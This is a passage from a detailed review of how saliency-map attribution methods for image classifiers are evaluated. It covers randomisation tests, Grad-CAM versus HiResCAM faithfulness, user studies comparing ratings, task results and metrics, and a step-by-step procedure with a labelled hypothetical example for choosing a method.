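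(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in maps A and B, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. In deep networks, plain gradients resemble noise, so they have an unearned advantage over smoother maps.

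Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, neither trained nor random upper layers can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. An accurate map should then stay partly the same, so a method could score better by being less faithful.

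Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation scores with an occlusion test that replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Blurring may favour Guided Backpropagation because it removes edges, which the method marks. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to rank methods by how much randomisation changes their maps. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether scrambling has an effect.

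Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, but the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Another version doesn't compare the maps directly. It scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

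Score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity is the entropy of the map's distribution of values, and a faithful map should become more disordered when the network does. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad on this score. But the score has problems too, because in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random values, which should come last.

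All the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat when they scrambled the network, so all of them pass a yes-or-no test, including Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' evaluation. A method needs to pass, because a map that never changes can't explain what a network has learned, but passing isn't enough, because random noise passes too.

### Grad-CAM can mark pixels that have no effect

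Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet it can mark the wrong place because it gives each feature map a single weight. HiResCAM, the alternative from Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

H = Σₖ (∂S_c/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. For the made-up network with two feature maps, the results are:

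```
Grad-CAM      HiResCAM

4   0         4   6
0   0         0  −2
```

HiResCAM keeps the largest contribution, which Grad-CAM leaves blank. Its values add up to 8, which is the whole score apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin proved that the values add up this way for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, because each gradient is then a weight of that layer. For display, the program sets negative values to zero, as in Grad-CAM.

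The guarantee doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. The choice also makes no difference at the last convolutional layer of standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, because they have the structure that CAM requires, so averaging the gradients loses nothing.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a network known to ignore part of every image. They built a variant of VGG-16 in which the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the layers above were permanently set to zero. As a result, the bottom 24% of every photograph had no effect on any class score. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a version without this restriction.

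The researchers then made 200 test images, each showing two animals of the same kind, with one mostly inside the dead strip at the bottom. For each map, they divided the strength in the strip by the strength of the whole map, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of the squared values. A uniform map would score 49% and a correct one 0%. Grad-CAM averaged about 22%, Grad-CAM++ about 29% and HiResCAM 0%.

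Grad-CAM fails here because a filter that responds to the upper animal usually responds to the lower one too. Grad-CAM gives the filter's feature map a positive weight because its upper part is useful, then applies the same weight to the lower part. The resulting map is readable and plausible because it marks two animals of the right kind, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect that one of them had no influence on the model's output.

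HiResCAM's map had a different error: it left the bottom 61% of the photograph blank, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the score. Each cell of the last feature maps depends on a wide area of the photograph, so pixels below the last active row could still influence the score. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to the cells of the feature maps, not to the photograph's pixels.

### What people see in the two maps

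Draelos and Carin also asked people to compare the two kinds of map. They used a variant of ResNet-34 that ends in one fully connected layer without averaging, so the guarantee applied. For each of 250 pairs of a photograph and a class, Mechanical Turk workers saw both maps side by side, unlabeled, and chose which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Ties were allowed. Five workers judged each pair, and 42 people gave 3,750 answers in total.

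The table shows the percentage of answers that favoured each method for four of the 20 classes. The remaining answers were ties.

| | Bigger: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | Smoother: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM | More focused on object: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71 / 14 | 52 / 38 | 53 / 26 |
| Person | 52 / 36 | 68 / 25 | 65 / 22 |
| Bus | 44 / 38 | 47 / 27 | 38 / 47 |
| Potted plant | 22 / 68 | 50 / 40 | 40 / 45 |

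Workers more often called the Grad-CAM map smoother for all 20 classes, more focused on the object for 18 and bigger for 16. Draelos and Carin didn't ask which map was clearer or which one people preferred. But smoothness and good coverage of the object raised people's ratings in other studies, so workers would probably have chosen the Grad-CAM map.

It would also have ranked higher on overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, by 31.8% to 29.1%. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of a map's accuracy and suggest using it to judge the network instead. If a map is known to be accurate, low overlap means the network relies on the background.

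On this network, the more object-centred map described the score less accurately. The researchers measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells, and it was zero for HiResCAM and above zero for Grad-CAM in every class. HiResCAM's distance had to be zero, because its formula is the definition of those contributions. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging the gradients altered the maps of a realistic network as well as those of a made-up one.

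Draelos and Carin give examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was basing its predictions on the right organ. Asking doctors how clear the maps were would not have revealed the error, so any comparison of attribution methods needs to test faithfulness as well as readability. These are selected examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

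## Do ratings, task results and computed metrics favour the same method?

Ratings, task results and computed metrics often favour different attribution methods. If all three ranked the methods alike, researchers could use the metrics alone and skip studies with people. Kares and colleagues applied all three to the same saliency maps to test whether metrics could replace such studies.

### One experiment with all three kinds of measure

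Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information and communication technology and randomly assigned them to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. LIME hides patches of a photograph and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. The analysis covers 166 people, and about half of the participants had never worked with saliency maps. Everyone judged the same ResNet-50 network.

Each of the 12 trials covered one ImageNet class. Participants saw three photographs of the class with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's photographs the network labels correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the network would label correctly. After the last trial, they filled in questionnaires with five-point scales.

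Satisfaction ratings were nearly equal across the three groups, and average trust in the maps ranged from 3.34 to 3.41. The confidence intervals are consistent with a satisfaction gap of at most about a third of a point between Grad-CAM and either of the other methods.

The tasks did separate the methods:

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when estimating the network's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.08 | 20.28 | 21.31 |
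| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks. It beat Guided Backpropagation significantly only on the accuracy estimates, by 2.20 points (confidence interval 0.16 to 4.24). These differences were small, but they did not show up in the questionnaires.

People also overrated their own skill. After two practice trials, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then got 37% to 40% of the single photographs wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

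Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid Grad-CAM's heatmaps over a clearly visible photograph, showed the photograph only faintly behind LIME's patches, and gave the Guided Backpropagation maps no background. Every group saw the original photograph directly above the map, but the Guided Backpropagation group had to match the two mentally. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped, and all three may have done harm, with Grad-CAM doing the least.

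Before collecting the data, Kares and colleagues predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both ratings and tasks, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later replaced the predictions with open questions because they found the literature on edges and surfaces more mixed than they had first thought. In the results, Guided Backpropagation did not come first on either ratings or tasks.

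### Guided Backpropagation wins more metrics than the paper reports

The researchers also computed seven metrics for the maps that participants saw. Monotonicity is the correlation between the pixels' map values and the class probability as a program inserts the pixels. Average sensitivity is the average change in a map after small changes to the photograph.

| | Better score, according to the paper | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
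|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | high | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | low | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | high | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | low | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | low | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | low | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | high | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

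By this count, Guided Backpropagation does best on four metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. However, the paper seems to interpret sparseness scores backwards. Kares and colleagues describe sparseness as a count of non-zero values, so a low score would mean a concise map. But they computed it with Quantus, a software library of metrics for explanations, whose documentation defines sparseness as a Gini index and lists higher scores as better. DEEL's *Sparseness*, a documentation page for another library, gives the same interpretation of the score.

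Reversing the direction of the sparseness score makes it rank the three methods in the same order as entropy. Guided Backpropagation then wins on five metrics, and Grad-CAM and LIME on one each. This widens the gap between the metrics and the task results, because Guided Backpropagation did worse on the accuracy estimates than one of the methods with a single win. However, the count of wins is a crude summary. Sparseness and entropy measure nearly the same thing, so counting both rewards Guided Backpropagation twice for concentrated maps. Insertion and deletion rank different methods first, although both are meant to test faithfulness.

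Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and other uses where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The method's poor results in the randomisation tests are a strong reason to doubt this suggestion.

### Do better scores go with better estimates?

A metric could fail to pick the best method and still identify the more helpful maps within each method. Kares and colleagues tested this by checking whether people's estimates of the network's accuracy were closer to the truth for classes whose maps had better scores. They ran 21 tests, one for each metric in each group, and 12 were significant. The table shows these 12, with the direction of sparseness corrected. "Closer" means that better scores went with more accurate estimates, and "further" means that they went with less accurate ones.

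| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | | | further |
| Deletion | | closer | closer |
| Monotonicity | | further | |
| Sparseness (corrected) | | closer | closer |
| Entropy | further | closer | |
| Average sensitivity | further | | further |
| Share inside the box | closer | closer | |

The paper counts both sparseness results as counterintuitive, for a total of seven surprising results and five expected ones. The correction reverses these totals, which removes much of the support for the paper's conclusion that developers may have to choose between simple maps and human understanding. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, more concentrated maps went with better estimates. Only Grad-CAM showed the reverse, and only on entropy.

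Surprisingly, with Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better on classes whose maps were less stable, as measured by average sensitivity. Kares and colleagues suggest that a sensitive map helps people judge how it reacts to tiny changes in a photograph. But participants never saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph, so they could not observe how the map reacted.

The share of the map inside the object's box looks like the most promising metric. For Grad-CAM, an extra ten percentage points inside the box was associated with estimates about 1.4 points closer to the truth. But *HIVE* and the study by Nguyen and colleagues found little connection between localisation and people's decisions. Colin and colleagues found no connection between faithfulness metrics and how well people predicted a classifier.

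All 12 results are weaker than they look. The researchers averaged each metric over the three maps in a trial, so within a group each metric has only 12 values, one per class. Their statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If people tend to guess about 75%, they will do well on any class where the network's true accuracy is near 75%, whatever the maps look like. A metric that happens to be high for those classes will then seem to predict people's success, and 12 classes are too few to rule this out.

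### Müller's review of 68 studies

One experiment with three methods can't settle how much the choice of method matters. In *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Müller collected 68 studies from 52 publications that measured how people performed with saliency maps. Grad-CAM appeared in 57% of them.

Forty-seven of the studies compared maps with no maps. Of these, 26 (55.3%) found a benefit, 33 (70.2%) found no effect, and 14 (29.8%) found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes. They also don't measure the size of the effects, since a study that found a general benefit and harm in a single condition counts once under each. Müller set no minimum standard for methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of performance, so some of the benefits and harms may be noise.

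The task explains much of the variation. Müller distinguishes tasks that focus people on the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks that focus them on the image, such as making a diagnosis.

| What people had to do | Did saliency maps help? |
|---|---|
| Detect a bug or bias in the AI | Usually |
| Learn how the AI tells two similar classes apart | Yes, in both studies |
| Understand why the AI confuses two classes | No, in all three studies |
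| Classify images, whether easy or difficult | Rarely |
| Learn a difficult classification, with maps as feedback during training | Yes, in both studies |

The evidence for some rows is thin. In the second row, Colin and colleagues and *CRAFT* used the same two leaf families. The evidence on bias detection is broader and includes interviews with developers, but the benefit was limited. In two studies, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased AI for sale, though they didn't reject it completely.

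Müller argues that maps help when a person needs to know *where* something is. In a study that asked people to estimate the age of a face, maps didn't improve the estimates, presumably because people already knew where to look for wrinkles but couldn't turn them into a number of years. Distorted maps worked no worse than normal ones. Location does matter in chess, where one kind of saliency map helped experienced players choose their moves. Two other kinds highlighted too few squares or too many, which made them play worse.

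Whether the AI was right also affected how useful the maps were, but in opposite ways for the two kinds of task. When people focused on the AI, maps mostly helped when it was wrong, and had no effect or did harm when it was right. The study by Yang and colleagues fits this pattern. When people focused on the image, maps helped only if the AI was right. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. This reversal makes sense because a strange map can alert someone looking for the AI's faults, while someone classifying an image needs the map to mark the right place.

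### How much does the choice of method matter?

Müller warns against concluding from the review's figures that the choice of method matters most. Different explanation methods led to different performance in 36 of the 68 studies, while the AI's correctness made a difference in 14. But 54 studies varied the method, often comparing several at once, so many were likely to find some difference. Individual studies rarely used more than one task, so they had little chance of detecting the task's influence, which shows up only when a reviewer compares studies.

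The 36 studies also include comparisons with other kinds of explanation, such as example photographs. Among the 38 studies that used more than one version of a saliency map, 18 found a difference in performance, nine found none, and 11 didn't compare the versions. The differences were clearest when people had to name the object in a photograph from only the fragments each method had selected. Performance on that task depends directly on the method, because a bad selection hides the object.

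Results were mixed in other tasks. Grad-CAM maps helped people judge whether an AI had relied on a flaw in its training data, but people given Integrated Gradients maps did no better than chance. Several other studies found no difference between methods. The best method could also depend on the image. People recognised fragments chosen by XRAI more easily when a single object defined the class, and fragments chosen by Grad-CAM more easily when the class was a complex scene.

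Map quality had little effect on performance in several studies that compared normal maps with maps that marked irrelevant areas. In one of them, well-placed maps were a disadvantage because people agreed with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

The evidence suggests that no explanation method is reliably best across tasks. Müller goes further, concluding that factors related to the explanation method had surprisingly little impact. That seems slightly too strong, because two-thirds of the studies that compared versions of saliency maps found a difference. In 19 of 25 studies, people did worse with plain saliency maps than with extended maps or other kinds of explanation.

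### Preferences that change with the task

Müller's review left out opinions, so it can't show whether people prefer the explanations that help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using simpler explanations than saliency maps. People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

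In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation used photographs or ingredient lists, but 62% of them preferred the photographs. In another experiment, people could see the AI's recommendation while judging the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted the AI more with the lists.

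People preferred the lists, but the photographs made the AI's errors easier to catch. When the AI was wrong, people made the right decision 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% of the time with the lists. When it was right, the scores were close, at 78% and 81%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they prefer the explanation that is easier to use. When they make their own decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation, and a list of ingredients may make the AI look competent. A third study fits this account. Eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them study the explanations more closely, and eight of them preferred the photographs.

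However, the two main experiments also differed in that people who predicted the AI's answer saw the meal's true fat content, which may have changed how they used the explanations. The result is still a reason for caution about prediction tests of saliency maps, because a method that helps people predict a classifier's output may not help them decide when to believe it.

### Comparisons from 2026

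*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input. Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds to different combinations of the others. The study used tabular data instead of images, in tasks such as fraud detection, and showed the values as bar charts. Its 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases, with and without explanations.

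No version reliably made people more accurate. Three clearly raised the odds of a higher confidence rating, by 49% to 58% compared with no explanation. The version people found clearest was not one of these three, so even ratings of confidence and clarity can favour different methods.

The versions that scored best on the metrics produced some of the least clear explanations. Compared with the average, the odds of a "clear" rating were 43% lower for the version with the best deletion score and 32% lower for the version with the sparsest explanations and the best insertion score. Across individual cases, sparser explanations were also associated with lower confidence, which contradicts the usual assumption that people find short explanations easier to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that the results may differ for images.

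*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found a similar mismatch for explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. The metrics were only weakly related to people's ratings, and the relationship varied greatly between datasets. Combining several metrics didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings and often made them worse.

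Opinions and metrics can agree when they measure the same quality. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared seven methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. In an online study, 33 people marked where they saw a named subject in a painting, such as a snake, then ranked seven saliency maps by how well each matched the marked area. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM ranked highest, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked lowest.

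A localisation metric put the same three methods at the bottom. On one collection of paintings, Schneider counted a success if a box drawn around the map's main region overlapped the annotated box by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP Surgery succeeded 52% of the time, LeGrad 44%, Grad-CAM 27% and Grad-CAM++ 24%. (LeGrad's maps came from a different version of CLIP, so its score partly reflects the model.)

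This agreement isn't surprising, because the rankings and the metric both measure plausibility, meaning how well a map covers the named subject. People also agreed much more about concrete subjects than abstract ones. Their agreement was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their rankings varied widely for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. Participants didn't use the maps to predict or check CLIP's output, so Grad-CAM's low rank here doesn't conflict with its lead on the tasks set by Kares and colleagues.

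## How should a comparison be run and a method chosen?

No attribution method is reliably best across tasks, so a team that wants to show people saliency maps has to compare methods on its own model and task. The procedure below starts with the cheapest steps so the team can rule out unsuitable methods before paying participants.

1. Name the viewer, the viewer's question and the decision that depends on the answer. Otherwise nobody can say what a better map would improve.
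2. Keep only the methods that can answer that question. A map can be accurate and still answer a different one.
3. Run randomisation tests on the actual model, because a result from one network may not hold for another.
4. Fix the display settings, or the comparison may measure colours and thresholds.
5. Pilot the maps for readability. If people can't tell what a map marks, a study of how they use it is premature.
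6. Run a task study, because neither ratings nor metrics reliably predict how well people perform.
7. Choose by a rule written before the data arrive, and let "no map" win. Otherwise the team can pick whichever measure favours the method it already likes.

### Listing what the viewer needs

For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight people who worked with saliency maps and a radiologist who had never used them. All eight users had chosen their methods partly for their popularity. Their needs also conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps that mark very little, because colleagues had to check long protein sequences by hand. A developer of attribution methods wanted every relevant feature marked, because a sparse map might leave out a false cue.

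A saliency card is a structured summary of one method. It covers ten attributes, in three groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| How the method works | Whether it gives the same map every time; how much depends on the user's settings; how much access to the model it needs; computing time; how simply someone can say what the map means |
| What the map responds to | Changes to the image; to the chosen class; to the model |
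| What the viewer sees | Whether it marks only what is necessary; whether what stands out is what matters |

The cards can rule out a method quickly. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation each take around a hundredth of a second per photograph, while LIME takes around ten seconds and may give a different map each time. A method's settings can also matter a lot. Integrated Gradients usually compares an image with a black one, so it gives black pixels no importance. Boggust and colleagues point out that a black pixel on an X-ray may be part of a fracture.

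With the cards, people picked a method in a few minutes and could explain their choice. The interviews didn't test whether the method they picked improved their work.

### Matching the map to the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* sorts the questions people ask along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which is *contrastive* if the viewer names an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?") and *pointwise* if not ("Why husky?"). The second is granularity, or whether the question concerns a single class or a group of classes, such as all dogs.

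Most gradient-based methods can answer any of these questions if the backward pass starts from a different score:

| Question | Starting score |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | S_husky |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | S_husky − S_shih-tzu |
| Why husky and not another dog? | S_husky − the sum of the other dogs' scores |
| Why dog? | The sum of all dogs' scores |
| Why dog and not cat? | The sum of all dogs' scores − the sum of all cats' scores |

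The third recipe looks unbalanced. If the model can classify a hundred breeds, the other dogs' scores will outweigh the husky's, so subtracting their average would make more sense.

For Grad-CAM, the contrastive version averages the gradients of the score difference and leaves out the final ReLU, because negative values now count as evidence for the alternative. Gradients add up, so each feature map's weight is simply its weight for one class minus its weight for the other. Suppose one feature map responds to fur and another, equally active, responds to snow:

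| | Fur | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "wolf" | 2 | 1 |
| Weight for "husky" | 2 | −1 |
| Weight for "wolf and not husky" | 0 | 2 |

The map for "Why wolf?" is brightest on the fur, so a viewer might conclude that the classifier is sound. The map for "Why wolf and not husky?" marks only the snow. Both maps are correct, but someone checking whether the classifier relies on backgrounds would find the problem only in the contrastive map.

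The researchers also propose four metrics, one for each kind of question except the plain "Why husky?". To compute each metric, a program blacks out the top 10% of the map's pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and checks whether the class probabilities change as the question implies. For "Why car and not truck?", the probabilities of cars should fall and those of trucks should rise.

They tested five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and higher scores are better. Iterated Integrated Attributions combines gradients from several layers, and Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much it raises the class score when used as a mask.

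| | Class against class | Class against its group | Group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The order is the same in all four columns, so these results give little reason to use a different method for each question, only a different starting score. The four metrics use different formulas, so their values aren't comparable. The higher group scores therefore don't support the researchers' inference that groups are easier to explain than single classes.

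The ranking calls for caution, partly because three of the four researchers helped develop the winning method. That method came third on one older contrastive metric, and they blame the metric. Their class-against-class score can also reward an uninformative map. By its formula, the score is high if the winning class keeps its lead after the pixels marked as evidence for the runner-up are blacked out, so a map that marked empty sky would also score high.

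The experiments had no human participants, so they don't show that contrastive maps help viewers with contrastive questions. They also leave out both guided variants, although the taxonomy lists Guided Backpropagation as pointwise. I would still use the taxonomy at this stage, because writing down the question takes little effort and the wolf example shows how much the starting score can matter.

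### Screening the maps and fixing the display

The team then scrambles the weights of the network it plans to use and drops any method whose maps look the same afterwards. This check is pass-or-fail and should not be used to rank methods. If the question involves two classes, the team should also make a map for each class from the same photograph and drop any method that gives nearly the same map for both.

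The team should record the display settings, namely the layer, the enlargement method, the treatment of negative values, any cap or threshold, the colour scale and the transparency. The same record could include Sarpong and Commey's proposed ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Every group should see the photograph equally clearly, which the groups in Kares and colleagues' experiment did not.

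Using the same display settings for every method isn't always fair, since a threshold that suits a smooth map can erase one made of thin lines. A reasonable compromise is to spend the same effort tuning each method's display, using photographs that won't appear in the study.

### Piloting for readability

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a format that would suit a pilot. Each of its 200 participants looked at 31 heatmaps over photographs containing at least two objects, without knowing which object each map was for. One heatmap was so clear that a wrong answer suggested guessing, and 98% of participants got it right.

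A map that correctly marks snow doesn't belong to any object, so checking backgrounds requires a different question. Participants could say whether the map mainly marks the animal, the ground or the sky, or they could outline the marked area. A dozen people should be enough to expose gross problems, but not to rank similar methods.

Pilots can also show that an explanation is too complicated to test as it stands. One network in *HIVE* had 511 decision points and used up to ten of them for each photograph. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the main study showed the network's earlier decisions and asked people to make only the last two. Changes like this are acceptable only before the main study starts.

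### Designing the task study

Each participant should see only one kind of map, because someone who has already studied a model with Grad-CAM will bring that knowledge to the next method. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people interpret attributions, used separate groups for this reason and included a group that saw no explanations.

Comparison with the no-map group shows whether maps help at all. Another group should see an uninformative map, like the control map in Colin and colleagues' experiments. The photographs must include enough that the model gets right and enough that it gets wrong to score the two kinds separately.

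Comprehension checks remove people who haven't understood the task. Kares and colleagues asked three multiple-choice questions, let people reread the instructions after a mistake, and removed anyone who made another. Such checks can exclude many people. *CoAX* kept 335 people and excluded 165, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) needed 244, recruited 352 and excluded 107.

Running these checks before assigning people to groups is safer. If one kind of map is harder to understand, a check on that map will remove more of the weaker participants from its group, and the method will look better than it is.

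The team should also preregister the study by publishing a dated plan of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies of this kind. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants when comparing two groups with 80% power. It makes sense for a general claim about Grad-CAM, but a team choosing a display for its own staff can reasonably accept a higher risk of a false positive.

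### How many people does the study need?

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey of 220 user studies of explainable AI, most of which did not justify their sample size.

The usual way to find how many people a study needs is a power calculation, which gives the number needed for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. When comparing several groups, researchers often measure effect size with *f*, the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores within a group. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, group averages of 60%, 63.5% and 67% give an *f* of about 0.18.

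Kares and colleagues report that three groups needed 174 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size *f* of 0.175. They paid each person £6, so 174 people would cost £1,044 before fees.

That sample size looks too small. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports needing about 53 people per group to detect an *f* of 0.25 with the same power, in a design with three groups for each type of explanation. The required number grows with 1/*f*², so an *f* of 0.175 needs about twice as many people per group, or roughly 320 in total, which would cost £1,920. With 174 people, the chance of detecting the effect is only slightly above 50%.

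Adding the two control groups brings the total to about 400 people, or 80 per group, and the cost to £2,400. A shorter task can be much cheaper. One *HIVE* study of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 people, who took about seven minutes each.

### A worked choice

Suppose a wildlife agency buys image classifiers that tell pairs of similar animals apart. It wants its field staff, who have no training in machine learning, to check whether each classifier relies on backgrounds and decide whether to accept it or send it back. The staff ask a contrastive question, such as "Why wolf and not husky?" The candidate saliency methods are Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, each computed from the difference between the two class scores.

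The closest evidence comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and compared them with normal networks. The table shows structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
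|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the reliant network, compared with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map from the reliant network, compared with the normal network's map of the same tagged X-ray | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Guided Backpropagation matched the ideal map best, but its maps from the two networks were also the most alike. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted could easily think a network relied on it when it didn't. Both scores may be high partly because its maps have clean, dark backgrounds, which raise structural similarity. The researchers didn't test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM.

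Unlike a tag, snow also has few edges, so Guided Backpropagation may leave it dark even if the classifier relies on it, and Guided Grad-CAM would then do the same. This favours Grad-CAM, but the study would need to test that prediction. Suppose all three methods pass the randomisation test on the agency's networks, and pilot participants find Guided Grad-CAM the clearest.

For the task study, the agency needs classifiers whose reliance on backgrounds is known. It trains 12, half of them on photographs in which the background predicts the animal. To check whether a classifier relies on the background, it can use Adebayo and colleagues' *spurious score*. For the wolf classifier, the agency adds snow to snowless photographs that the classifier doesn't label "wolf" and measures how often the label changes to "wolf". The researchers called a network reliant if its score was above 0.85 and normal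 if it was below 0.1.

The agency assigns 80 people to each of the five groups. For each classifier, participants see eight photographs with the classifier's answers, half of which are wrong, and say whether it relies on the background. People without maps can still do better than guessing, because they may notice that every animal the classifier calls a wolf is standing in snow.

The agency sets its rule in advance. A method qualifies if it raises the average score by at least ten percentage points over both control groups and the confidence intervals for both differences are entirely above zero. If more than one method qualifies, the agency chooses the one with the highest average. If none does, staff get no map. Because any of the three methods could qualify by chance, the agency uses 98.3% intervals instead of 95%. With a standard deviation of 16 points, each interval extends about six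 points either side of the difference.

In the first made-up outcome, there is a clear winner:

| | Reliant classifiers caught | Sound classifiers accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 56% | 62% | 59% |
| Uninformative map | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 74% | 46% | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 72% | 60% | 66% |

Grad-CAM scores 14 points higher than showing no map, with an interval from 8 to 20, so the agency chooses it even though Guided Grad-CAM looked clearer in the pilot. People who see Guided Backpropagation maps catch almost as many reliant classifiers as people who see Grad-CAM maps, but they also reject more than half of the sound ones. A study that included only reliant classifiers would not have measured those rejections.

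In the other outcome, the averages are 61% with no map, 60% with the uninformative map, 63% with Grad-CAM, 60% with Guided Backpropagation and 62% with Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's gain over no map is 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. This interval and those for the other two methods are entirely below ten points, so the agency can conclude that none of the maps helps enough to be worth showing.

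With 20 people per group, Grad-CAM's interval would run from about −10 to 14. That result would also be "not significant", but it would be consistent with both a useful gain and serious harm. Staff would still get no map under the rule, but the agency would have learned little about whether maps help.

Satisfaction ratings shouldn't overturn either decision. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and nobody can confirm that an ordinary classifier's saliency maps are fully correct.

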